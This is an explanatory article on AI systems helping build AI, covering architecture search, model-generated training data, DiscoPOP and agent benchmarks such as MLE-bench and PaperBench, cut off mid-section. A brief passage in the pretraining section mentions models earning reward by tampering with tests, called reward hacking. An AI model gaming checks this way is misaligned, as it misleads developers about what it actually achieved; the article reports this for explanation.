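# Language models designing language models: what AI developers are attempting and what automated machine learning research has achieved

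## What it means for a language model to design a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text one fragment at a time. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on very large ones. People once did all the work of building these models, but developers now give a growing share of it to existing models, which write code, sort and produce training text, run experiments and sometimes suggest what to try next. Researchers call this automated AI research, or the automation of AI R&D (research and development). It could eventually lead to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a model develops its own successor, which then develops the next. The idea is decades old. In 1964, the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than people would bring about an "intelligence explosion", as quoted in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues,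 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University.

People use the phrase "AI that builds AI" for many arrangements, from a coding tool to a system that builds its own successor. Telling these arrangements apart takes some knowledge of what building an AI system involves.

### Making a language model

Training a language model adjusts its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. SmolLM3, a small model from the company Hugging Face, has about 3 billion weights, and the company described in unusual detail how it made the model.

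Designing a language model starts with the architecture, the plan of the network. Hugging Face wanted a model that would run on users' own devices, which have limited memory. According to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), that ruled out a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some parts of the network process each fragment of text but all of them must sit in memory. The company chose a plain "dense" network instead.

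The designer next chooses the optimizer, the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its weights. Its learning rate sets the size of each change, and the designer has to decide how that rate varies over the run. In Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the rate climbs to 0.0002 over the first 2,000 updates, stays there for most of the run, and falls in a straight line to zero over the last 10%. The run took roughly 4.7 million updates of 2.36 million tokens (fragments of text) each, or about 11 trillion tokens in total. The slow start keeps early errors from changing the weights too much, and the final decline lets the weights settle. A different peak, or a decline over the last 20%, would have produced a somewhat different model from the same text.

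Designing a language model also involves choosing its training text. In a typical data filter, a language model grades a sample of web pages for how much a student could learn from them. A small program that takes little compute to run learns to imitate those grades and then scores billions of pages, and the developer drops every page below a cut-off. Someone has to decide what the language model should grade for and where to set the cut-off. A strict filter leaves cleaner text but less of it, and may throw out useful pages that do not look like a textbook.

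In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict this text. Pretraining SmolLM3 took 24 days on 384 processors. Decisions at this stage include when to change the mix of web text, code and mathematics, and what to do if the error suddenly jumps. Post-training then turns the model into a useful assistant through examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and a reward function scores the attempts. For a mathematics problem, the function can simply return 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if not. For a programming task, it might give a reward when the tests pass. The model can then earn the reward by tampering with the tests, an example of what researchers call reward hacking, so the designer must also decide which files the model may edit.

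All of this work requires evaluation. Developers try most choices on small models first, and they have to judge how large a difference between two test runs must be before it reflects more than luck. Hugging Face tested its ideas mainly on a model of 1 billion weights with 45 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the text in the final run. The work also depends on infrastructure, the code that spreads one model over hundreds of processors, either by giving each processor different layers or by splitting every layer between processors. The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"* reports that more than 4,000 scaling experiments went into a single manual on the subject. Published research leaves out much of this work. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) says that papers show only what worked and omit the night-time debugging.

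Designing a language model takes many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how an improvement reaches a major model: researchers think of it, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch the bugs and then merge it into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest.

### Six phases of research work

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, proposes a common list of the tasks in AI research and development. The list is modeled on O\*NET, a database economists use to break about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Epoch AI found the O\*NET entry for computer scientists far too coarse. Its own list has more than sixty tasks in six phases, and it split a task wherever it thought AI might take over the parts at very different times. It decided against sorting tasks by pretraining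 and post-training because some, such as writing experiment code, would appear under both.

| Phase | What belongs to it | A typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choosing whether to scale up a new post-training recipe |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Proposing a new learning-rate schedule and the small runs to test it |
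| Build | Code and datasets | Programming the schedule; making the data filter |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, service to users | Noticing that a run has gone wrong and restoring it |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Working out whether a gain in a small run is real |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing the memo on which others will act |

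The authors also grade each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, AI assists while a person leads the work. At 3, AI does large pieces under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at 5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The authors call the grades quite subjective and acknowledge that future systems might make progress in ways unlike human research, which their list would not cover. OpenAI has since sorted its own records by the six phases, and Anthropic has graded its research on the scale, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports.

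The time a phase takes does not reflect its importance. Researchers interviewed for an earlier Epoch AI study said that they form hypotheses quickly and spend their time on implementation, and that both are crucial. AI could therefore save most of a researcher's working week in the Build and Run phases while people still made every choice that sets the project's direction.

### A ladder of involvement

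A claim about a whole model should be judged by which decisions people still made, not by a grade for a single task. The ladder below orders the cases on that basis, with the learning-rate schedule as its main example.

1. The model writes code to order. An engineer has already chosen the schedule and asks for the function that computes it.
2. The model searches within a space that people defined. They say which settings may vary and which score counts, and the model tries combinations. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a standing test of this kind: Claude receives code that trains a small model and must make it run faster while it still passes the same correctness checks.
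3. The model produces data or feedback for a successor, so that its output shapes the next model's weights directly. Toner and colleagues report that language models filter training data and grade solutions at massive scale. One workshop participant from a leading developer was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for reinforcement learning.
4. The model proposes the idea. It suggests a kind of schedule that nobody had put among the options, and a person decides whether the idea deserves a test.
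5. The model runs a whole project, from the idea through code and experiments to a conclusion. People set the problem and check the result.
6. The model develops a successor without people. It also picks the goals, shares out the processors and judges when the new model is finished.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) see evidence that AI can do relevant software engineering, create datasets and optimize a defined measure, but they call whole research projects an obvious gap. Anthropic writes of the final step that "we are not there yet" and that it is not inevitable. Developers also need not move from one step to the next, since one can rely heavily on training data made by models without ever asking a model for ideas.

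The best-known figure in this debate comes from Anthropic, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The figure counts lines that reached production and that the company can attribute to Claude. A line that implements a new training method counts the same as a line in a routine clean-up. The figure leaves out ideas dropped after one look and decisions to trust a result. In Epoch's terms, it covers part of Build. Saying "AI designed the model" would also be a claim about Decide, Design and Analyze, and there Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose.

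The 80% also includes design work. Anthropic says that its engineers can now give Claude a goal without a method, and finding the method involves design decisions. The company also argues that rare inventions, such as the Transformer architecture on which today's leading models are based, matter less than the routine of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, more of a model's design happens in ordinary engineering than an outsider would guess. But somebody still chooses which repairs and experiments are worth the computing time, and a count of lines doesn't measure those choices.

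### Automation, acceleration and self-improvement

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses "automation" for any use of AI to carry out parts of the research process, from supplying a few hypotheses to staffing entire teams, and treats faster progress as a possible effect. Toner and colleagues instead define automated AI R&D as any use of AI that accelerates progress. The narrower usage of Chan and colleagues, which concerns who does the work, is more practical because it can describe a laboratory that has automated a great deal but gained little time.

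Such a laboratory is quite possible, for a reason that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. Suppose that AI takes over a share *p* of the time a project used to need and does that share *s* times faster. If the steps follow one another, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *p* at 80% and *s* at 10, the project runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 5, because the remaining fifth of the time does not shrink. Since *p* is a share of time, AI writing 80% of the code does not by itself make *p* 80%. If coding took half of a project and AI did four fifths of it instantly, *p* would be 40% and the project would run about 1.7 times as fast. Training time also limits the speed-up. SmolLM3 trained for 24 days, and having AI write the program would have shortened that only if the program ran faster.

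The formula is a simplification, because people rearrange their work when part of it takes less effort. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) offers a more general model, in which the effect depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. Anthropic has already found that human review became a bottleneck as the volume of code rose, and OpenAI expects computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate to matter more as other obstacles are removed. Even with these bottlenecks, AI might speed up research substantially while people still do some of it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility.

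Recursive self-improvement (RSI) adds feedback, with each better model helping more in building the next. Usage of this term varies too. Fortune (2026) describes RSI as the use of models to design and build the next generation "with little human intervention", while Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. OpenAI writes of "full RSI", which implies that there is also a partial kind, in which people still take part. The partial kind is the more useful concept for following developments, since feedback can begin long before the work is fully automated.

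When models speed up research on their successors, progress can accelerate or level off, depending on how the gains change from one generation to the next. If every generation made research on the next one 20% faster than before, research would run about six times as fast after ten generations. If the gain instead halved each time, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, research would never reach 1.5 times its original speed. Toner and colleagues found no consensus among their experts on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or to level off.

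### What changes, and what the next round inherits

Many systems that their makers describe as self-improving change the harness, the software around a model that turns it into an agent, rather than the model's weights. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, so that it can execute code, read the results and choose its next step. The harness holds the instructions, the tools, the memory and the rules of the loop. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey whose title means "recursive self-improvement", cites a coding agent called ELITE that rewrote its own harness and went from 60.0% to 85.6% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, with the same base model. A better harness gets more out of what a model has already learned. Changing what it has learned requires changing the weights, usually by training, which costs more and is harder to check.

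The survey puts harness changes and weight changes on separate levels of a five-step scale, which it describes as a working framework, not an industry standard. It also sets two conditions for self-improvement that apply to both kinds of change. First, the gain must last. A model that thinks longer about one problem may answer it better, but the model is unchanged on the next call. A rewritten harness lasts if the system saves it and starts the next round from it. Whether a weight change lasts is less simple, because developers usually begin pretraining a new generation from random weights. The successor then inherits the filtered text, training code, reward functions and tests, but not the old weights.

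His second condition is that the improved system must be able to keep improving. If people have to design a new search and a new way of scoring for the next round, the system has completed one piece of automated optimization. If a model finds a way to train 10% faster, every later run gets the same 10% saving. The improvement compounds only if the model trained with the faster method finds the next improvement sooner than its predecessor would have, or finds a bigger one.

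## Architecture search and model-made training data, 2016 to 2024

Programs were designing neural networks several years before language models could write useful code. These early programs searched among options that people had specified. From 2022, researchers used language models to write and grade training examples for other models. In 2023 and 2024 they began asking language models for new architectures, reward functions and training methods.

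### Neural architecture search

In neural architecture search, a program chooses the design of a neural network. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), from Google Brain, introduced the modern form. Zoph and Le represented a network's design as a string of choices and trained a second, small network, called the controller, to produce such strings.

Their main test was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. For each layer the controller picked the height and width of the filters (the windows through which the layer scans the picture) from 1, 3, 5 or 7, and the number of filters from 24, 36, 48 or 64. That gives 64 options per layer and about 10²⁷ possible networks of 15 layers, even before the controller decides which layers to link directly to later ones. The search ran as a loop:

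1. The controller writes a plan one choice at a time. It draws each choice at random, with probabilities that depend on the choices before it.
2. The system builds that network, the "child", and trains it for 50 passes through the training pictures.
3. The child classifies 5,000 pictures that it did not train on. Its reward *R* is the best accuracy from the last five passes, cubed.
4. The controller's weights change so that the choices behind high rewards become more likely, and the loop starts again.

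Step 4 needs a trick, because no formula gives the slope of a child's accuracy with respect to the controller's weights. Zoph and Le used a rule called REINFORCE. For a batch of *m* children, the controller's weights θ move in the direction

(1/*m*) Σₖ Σₜ ∇θ log P(*a*ₜ | *a*₁ … *a*ₜ₋₁) · (*R*ₖ − *b*),

where *a*ₜ is the *t*-th choice in a plan, *R*ₖ the reward of child *k*, and *b* a running average of earlier results. If a child beats the average, the bracket is positive and every choice in its plan becomes more probable. If it falls short, they all become less probable.

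The search trained 12,800 child networks, 800 at a time on 800 processors. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), it took two weeks, which comes to about 11,000 processor-days. The best network classified small images with an error rate of 3.65%, against 3.74% for a similar hand-designed network, although another hand-designed network had already reached 3.46%. People decided in advance where the network would reduce the image's resolution, and after the search they added 40 filters to every layer, which cut the error from 4.47% to 3.65%.

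A second search produced a recurrent cell, the repeating unit of the recurrent networks that then dominated language processing. On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, the new cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. Google added the cell to its public TensorFlow software, but the Transformer appeared in 2017 and soon displaced recurrent networks in language work, which removed most of the demand for a better recurrent cell.

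### The random-search criticism

Zoph and Le had found their controller clearly better than random search. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, argued that the field's random-search baselines were too weak. On the Penn Treebank task, the random baseline had tried only one architecture in the paper on ENAS, a leading method, and eight in the paper on DARTS, another. Li and Talwalkar gave random search the same computing budget as DARTS, two processor-days, and stopped weak candidates early. Their search tried more than 300 architectures and reached a perplexity of 56.4. The published figure for ENAS was 56.3, but retraining the ENAS architecture had given 58.6.

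Li and Talwalkar then added weight sharing, a shortcut used by the methods they were criticising, to random search. Under weight sharing, all candidate networks use one common set of weights, so the search can score thousands of candidates without training each from scratch. Random search with weight sharing scored 55.5, slightly better than the 55.7 published for DARTS (lower is better). A repeat with different random numbers gave 56.5, so luck alone could move the score by more than the gap between the methods. A network designed by hand scored 54.4, better than any of them. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 architecture-search papers from major conferences and found that none could be reproduced exactly, because code, random seeds or records of tuning were missing.

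The criticism does not apply to every search, but if random picks do nearly as well as a trained controller, much of the credit belongs to the people who drew up the list of options. Comparison with random picks is also a useful check on later systems in which a language model makes the picks.

### Evolving programs instead of choosing parts

Le and other researchers at Google then replaced the controller with evolutionary search. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Le and Liang, 2019) describes a search that kept a population of 100 architectures. In each round it drew 30 at random, copied the best one with small random changes, trained the copy on English–German translation and removed the worst of another random 30. Because the search space held about 7 × 10¹¹⁵ models, the researchers started the population from the Transformer itself. They gave longer training only to candidates with above-average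 results. Each search used 200 of Google's TPU processors.

The resulting Evolved Transformer matched the original large Transformer with 37.6% fewer weights, and its largest version set a record for English–German translation. It did not become the standard. *Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020) reports that a simple random search in a smaller, carefully designed space beat the Evolved Transformer.

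A follow-up, *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021), had more lasting influence. It used evolutionary search to rewrite the Transformer's program at the level of elementary operations such as addition and logarithm. The search tested about 25,000 candidates for the lowest error within a fixed amount of training. The winner contained many changes, some of them pointless, such as multiplying internal values by −1.12. When So and colleagues tested the changes separately, two accounted for most of the gain. One adds a small convolution to the attention layers, mixing each position with its close neighbours. The other squares the output of the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. At 500 million weights, Primer needed 4.2 times less training compute to match a standard Transformer. Squaring takes one line of code, and Nvidia later used it in its Nemotron-4 language models.

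In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) removed more of the human design than earlier searches had. They noted that earlier search spaces were dense with good solutions, which helps explain why random search had worked well. Their evolutionary search could use 65 mathematical operations of roughly high-school level and was given no machine learning concepts. Each candidate program had three functions, one to set up the memory, one to predict and one to learn from the correct answer, and all three started empty. Good programs were so rare that even for a trivial task, random search could need about 10¹² tries to find one.

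The evolutionary search nevertheless found two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard way of reducing errors step by step. On simplified image tasks it then found techniques that researchers already knew, including averaging the weights over training. When Real and colleagues supplied little data, it produced something like dropout, which injects noise so that a network does not memorise its examples. These were rediscoveries on tiny problems, and the programs had little practical use, but the method led to an optimizer that was used in production.

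### Lion and what entered practice

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used the approach of *AutoML-Zero* to search for optimizers. The evolutionary search started from AdamW, the usual choice for training Transformers, and inserted, deleted or altered one statement of the program at a time. Each candidate trained a small model for up to 20 minutes on one TPU. Many candidates overfitted, improving on these small tasks while getting worse on larger ones, so Chen and colleagues put the promising ones through tests 10 and then 100 times larger. The whole search used about 3,000 TPU-days. In a random search, the best of 2 million programs was still much worse than AdamW.

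The surviving program was cluttered. Chen and colleagues removed an arcsine and a clipping step that made no difference, and found that three statements amounted to dividing a number by its own absolute value, which leaves only its sign. They called the simplified result Lion. For a weight *w*, with gradient *g* (the direction in which the error rises) and momentum *m* (a running average of past gradients), each step computes

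*c* = 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*

*w* ← *w* − η(sign(*c*) + λ*w*)

*m* ← 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*,

where η is the learning rate and λ pulls weights towards zero. Apart from that pull, every weight moves by the same amount and only the direction differs. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight and Lion keeps one, which saves memory.

Lion raised the accuracy of some image models by up to 2 percentage points and cut the compute needed for one kind of image pretraining to as little as a fifth. The gains for language models were smaller. Lion trained models up to twice as fast on two modest text collections, but on a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens, with models of up to 7.5 billion weights, it reached the same perplexity as Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of AdamW. The models trained with Lion did slightly better on follow-up tasks, for example averaging 61.7 against 61.3 on 21 language-understanding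 tests.

Google used Lion to train the model that predicts clicks on its search ads. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) notes that the abrupt switch between plus and minus in Lion's updates can keep some models from converging, and describes a smoother variant that uses the arctangent. Another evolutionary search, in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also produced updates based on the sign, though it kept parts of Adam and tested candidates in runs of only 500 steps. Developers of large language models mostly kept using AdamW, as Hugging Face did for SmolLM3 in 2025.

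The discoveries that entered practice were small changes that an engineer could add to an existing program. Chen and colleagues, and So and colleagues, obtained theirs by simplifying what evolutionary search had produced. A whole new architecture is harder to adopt because a laboratory has to rewrite and retune software that it has already optimized for the old one. Scale is also an obstacle, because a search has only enough computing power for small tests, and an advantage found in them may disappear in a large run. For example, Primer's wider internal layers helped greatly at about 35 million weights and much less in bigger models.

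### Language models as teachers

Language models first influenced their successors on a large scale through training data. Teaching a pretrained model to follow instructions takes many examples of requests with good answers. In 2022, Yizhong Wang and colleagues published *Self-Instruct*, a method for having a model write most of these examples. People wrote a small pool of tasks. The researchers gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model, a few of them at a time, and it wrote new tasks in the same style, with answers. A filter discarded tasks too similar to existing ones, and the rest were added to the pool. Finally, the researchers trained GPT-3 on the collection.

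A Stanford group soon changed this arrangement for its 2023 model Alpaca, using a stronger OpenAI model to write the training examples for a smaller model from Meta. Training a weaker model on a stronger model's output is called distillation. It works well for making cheap models, but the weaker model learns mostly what the stronger one could already do. Distillation alone therefore doesn't explain how the best models would get better.

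Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, also from 2022, replaced human judgements about harmful answers with a model's. Developers had been paying people to compare pairs of answers and training models to produce the kind that people preferred. Anthropic instead had a model apply a list of principles written by people. In the first stage, the model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer against a principle, rewrote it and was trained on the rewritten version. In the second, a model chose the better of two answers according to a principle, and its choices provided the reward for reinforcement learning. Anthropic still used human comparisons to train the model to be helpful.

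Eric Zelikman and colleagues showed in *STaR* (2022) how a model can learn from its own reasoning when the correct answers are available. Their loop runs as follows:

1. The model receives a set of problems and a few worked examples, and writes out its reasoning and an answer for each problem.
2. A program compares the answers with the correct ones and keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer.
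3. For each failed problem, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and tries again to write reasoning that leads to it. The program keeps the successful attempts without the hint.
4. The original model trains on everything kept.
5. The newly trained model replaces the old one in step 1, and the loop repeats until the results stop improving.

Each round restarts training from the original weights, so only the collected reasoning carries over to the next round. The correct answers let a model learn something that no teacher showed it. But the check covers only the final answer, so a faulty argument that happens to reach the right number goes into the training data with the good ones.

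Weizhe Yuan and colleagues dropped the need for known answers in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). Their model wrote several answers to each request, graded them itself and trained to prefer the higher-graded ones. Its grading improved along with its answers, at least over the few rounds they tried. But with no outside check, this training can reinforce the model's own grading mistakes. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described a related danger in *Nature* (2024). When each generation of models trained on the unfiltered output of the last, later generations gradually lost the rarer kinds of content. That is a reason to filter model-made data and combine it with human text, as developers generally do.

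By 2025, developers routinely used language models to make training data. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face used a larger model from the Chinese company Alibaba to write the reasoning examples for post-training. To make pairs of better and worse answers, it labelled the larger model's answer as better and a much smaller model's answer as worse, without anyone comparing the two. The filtering and grading by language models that Toner and colleagues reported in 2026 are part of the same practice. People still decide which model generates the data, which prompts it receives and which filter its output must pass.

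### Language models that propose the method

The evolutionary searches changed programs at random, which usually broke them. A language model trained on a lot of code can suggest changes that are more likely to work. In *EvoPrompting* (2023), Angelica Chen, David Dohan and David So, who had also worked on the Evolved Transformer and Primer, used a language model to produce the variations in an architecture search. The model combined or altered the code of successful networks to write new ones, and the search then trained and scored the results. The networks were small, but the search was no longer limited to a list of parts chosen in advance.

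*FunSearch*, published by Google DeepMind in December 2023, applied a similar loop to mathematics. Researchers wrote a program to score solutions and left one crucial function blank. A language model repeatedly rewrote that function, and the system added the best versions to the model's instructions as examples. FunSearch found larger solutions to a known problem in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, and better rules of thumb for packing items into containers. The method needs a scoring program that quickly and reliably rejects the model's many bad suggestions. Google DeepMind later extended FunSearch into AlphaEvolve, which edits whole programs.

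*Eureka* (2023), by Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues, brought the approach to reinforcement learning. GPT-4 read the code of a simulated robot's environment and wrote reward functions for the task. Each function was used to train a controller for the robot, and GPT-4 received a summary of the training before its next attempt. GPT-4's reward functions worked better than those written by human experts on most tasks. However, a reward function for making one robot hand spin a pen doesn't carry over to other problems.

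### DiscoPOP

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) used a language model to propose a general method for training language models. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, they asked GPT-4 for new loss functions, the formulas that turn a model's behaviour into the number that training reduces. They focused on preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected.

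The standard method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of its starting version, π_ref. For a request *x* with preferred answer *y*₊ and rejected answer *y*₋, let

ρ = log[π(*y*₊|*x*) / π_ref(*y*₊|*x*)] − log[π(*y*₋|*x*) / π_ref(*y*₋|*x*)].

ρ starts at zero and becomes positive when training raises the probability of the preferred answer by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. DPO uses the loss log(1 + *e*^(−βρ)), which falls as ρ grows. β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting version.

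GPT-4 received several known losses as code, together with their scores, and wrote a new one. If the code failed a basic test, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again. If it passed, Lu and colleagues used it to train a model with 7 billion weights and tested the model on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers GPT-4 marks out of 10. GPT-4 then received the score and proposed another loss. The system tested about 100 losses this way. In a trial run on image classification, GPT-4 tried one known idea, adjusted it, tried a different one and then combined the two, and the combination worked better than either.

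Lu and colleagues singled out a loss that they named DiscoPOP:

*f*(βρ) = (1 − *s*) · log(1 + *e*^(−βρ)) + *s* · *e*^(−βρ), with *s* = σ(βρ/τ) and τ = 0.05.

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so DiscoPOP blends DPO's logistic loss with an exponential one. The logistic loss dominates when ρ is strongly negative, the two have equal weight when ρ is zero, and the exponential loss dominates when ρ is strongly positive.

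With β at 0.05, as in the search, the blended loss slightly rewards the model for moving towards the rejected answer near the start of training, when ρ is close to 0. The loss is 0.847 at ρ = 0, rises to 0.875 at ρ = 1 and falls to 0.787 at ρ = −2. It pushes the model firmly towards the preferred answer only when ρ is well above zero. An expert would probably not have designed the formula this way on purpose, but Lu and colleagues noticed the bump in the loss and suggested that it might help by adding some randomness to training.

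The table compares DiscoPOP with DPO and with two other losses that GPT-4 proposed. The last three columns give the percentage of comparisons that the model won on tasks not used in the search, again with GPT-4 as judge.

| Loss | MT-Bench, out of 10 | Wins against GPT-4 | The same, corrected for length | Summaries, wins against human-preferred ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 12.81 ± 0.66 | 88.27 ± 1.07 |
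| DPO, model released by Hugging Face | 7.810 | 11.99 ± 1.00 | 14.73 ± 0.71 | not given |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68 ± 0.92 | 11.41 ± 0.57 | 84.71 ± 1.21 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07 ± 1.04 | 14.89 ± 0.66 | 88.54 ± 1.05 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21 ± 1.02 | 14.78 ± 0.67 | 87.63 ± 1.10 |

DiscoPOP's headline gain, a rise from 11.23% to 13.21% in wins against GPT-4, is modest. Each figure has a standard error of about one point, and on the length-corrected score the gap between the two models trained with plain DPO is almost as large as the gap between DiscoPOP and the weaker of them. On summaries, DiscoPOP shows no gain over DPO. DBAQL, the top scorer in the search, did worse than DPO on the new tasks, as expected if picking the best of 100 noisy results partly rewards luck. GPT-4 both wrote the losses and judged the answers, so any bias in its judgement could have influenced the search.

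DiscoPOP was also sensitive to its settings. In a test that trained a small model to write positive film reviews, DiscoPOP did better than DPO at some values of β. But at β = 0.01 the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, probably because it was caught in the dip on the wrong side of zero, and training broke down at β = 2.5 and above. The search had used only β = 0.05. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) instead tuned an adjustable family of losses on simulated movement tasks and then transferred the result to language models. Its comparison with DiscoPOP suggests that the two approaches could be combined.

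DiscoPOP showed that a language model could supply a workable training formula that people had not already written down. The researchers chose the problem, the form of the loss and the benchmark, and decided which results deserved a name. The search did not improve GPT-4, because the researchers used the new losses to train a much smaller model that did not help propose the next ones. Lu and colleagues suggested that in future work the trained models could write the code for new losses themselves.

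## Benchmarks of agents doing machine learning engineering, 2024 to 2026

In the DiscoPOP work, GPT-4 wrote one formula at a time and the researchers' own software did the rest. By late 2024, agents could do much of that other work too, including preparing the data and debugging the training script. Researchers built benchmarks to measure how well agents did this, each with a fixed task, a score that a program can compute, and some record of how people did on the same task.

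### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine learning contests, in which the organiser supplies data and a prediction problem, and the most accurate model wins. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 75 past Kaggle contests. Engineers picked these by hand from 586 candidates, according to *AutoMLGen* (2025). The agent gets the problem description and training data, and has 24 hours to produce a file of predictions. A grading program compares the result with the contest's old leaderboard and awards the medal that a person with that score would have won. In a large contest, a bronze medal means finishing in roughly the top tenth.

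OpenAI's o1-preview did best in the first round of tests, winning at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the contests. It ran in a harness called AIDE, which writes several complete solutions, scores them on data held back from training, and keeps improving the best. With eight attempts at each contest, o1-preview won a medal at least once in 34.1% of them. Changing the harness roughly halved GPT-4o's medal rate, from 8.7% of contests with AIDE to 4.4% with OpenHands, a general-purpose coding harness.

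In January 2026, a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that its agent ML-Master 2.0 won medals in 56.4% of the contests. Both models and harnesses had improved since 2024, and the medal rate doesn't separate their effects. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that the same model's results can differ dramatically between harnesses, and concludes that improving the harness alone does not give a model transferable engineering skill.

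The comparison with people is rough. Kaggle contestants often had months, but many worked in their spare time and with older tools. Winners also tend to publish their solutions, which later models may have been trained on. OpenAI checked whether this had inflated GPT-4o's scores and found no such effect, but newer models could still have benefited. *FML-bench* (2025) argues that the contests reward handling data pipelines and formatting submissions, which may draw attention away from understanding machine learning itself.

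### Research engineering against the clock

METR's RE-Bench (2024) is closer to the daily work of an AI laboratory. It has seven tasks, and in most of them the agent must lower a model's error or make a program run faster. In one, the agent must speed up a small program that runs on a graphics processor. In another, it must use experiments that need little compute to predict which settings would be best for a training run too large to try. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) points out that MLE-bench can compare each result with a leaderboard, while RE-Bench needs a reference solution. A score of 0 on RE-Bench means no improvement on the program supplied at the start, and 1 means matching the reference solution.

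METR had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts, using the same kind of hardware as the agents. About a quarter matched or beat the reference. METR then compared the experts with agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview at several time budgets.

| Total time allowed | Experts against the best agents |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The agents scored about four times as high |
| 8 hours | The experts were slightly ahead |
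| 32 hours | The experts scored about twice as high |

The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people, so they had tried many ideas while an expert was still getting to know the code. One of them produced a faster graphics program than any expert did. But the agents soon ran out of useful ideas, while the experts kept improving. For the 32-hour row, METR took the best result from several eight-hour human attempts, and it split the agents' time into shorter runs in the same way.

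The experts' advantage at longer budgets dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models. Comparing agents and experts at more than one time budget is still useful, because a comparison at two hours alone would have suggested that the agents were far better researchers. METR later added RE-Bench's tasks to the larger collection it uses to calculate time horizons.

### Reproducing papers and training speed-ups

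In *PaperBench* (2025), Giulio Starace and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether agents could reproduce published research. An agent receives one of 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference and must write all the code from scratch, without using the code that the paper's authors released. It must also supply a script that runs the experiments, and the graders run that script on a fresh machine.

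Starace and colleagues worked with the papers' authors to break each paper into a tree of requirements, 8,316 across all the papers, because a single mark for a whole paper would be too crude. Each branch ends in yes-or-no questions about whether the code contains a certain method, whether it ran, or whether the result agrees with the paper. A language model answers the questions, and a program combines the answers into a weighted score. If a branch has two requirements weighted 3 and 1, and the agent meets only the first, the branch scores 75%.

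Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% on average with a simple harness, and o1 scored 13.2%, partly because it tended to stop early. A harness that prevented the agent from finishing early raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%. On three of the papers, people who had or were pursuing machine learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while o1 scored 26.6%. The model was ahead at first, but the people overtook it after about a day, much as in RE-Bench.

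A cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, checks only whether the right code is present, without running it. The same o1 agent scored 43.4% on it, compared with 24.4% on the full test, which shows how much of a replication can go wrong after the code is written. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a smaller set of Code-Dev papers and stopped its agents after one hour, because the original tests had shown little improvement after that. Scores from these lighter versions are not comparable with scores from the full test.

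*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a narrower job based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of error in the shortest time. Between 2024 and spring 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to about 3 on the same eight processors. In each of the 19 tasks, the agent starts with one record-holder's training script and tries to reach the next record. It may also get hints about what the next record-holder changed, ranging from pseudocode to a description like a short paper.

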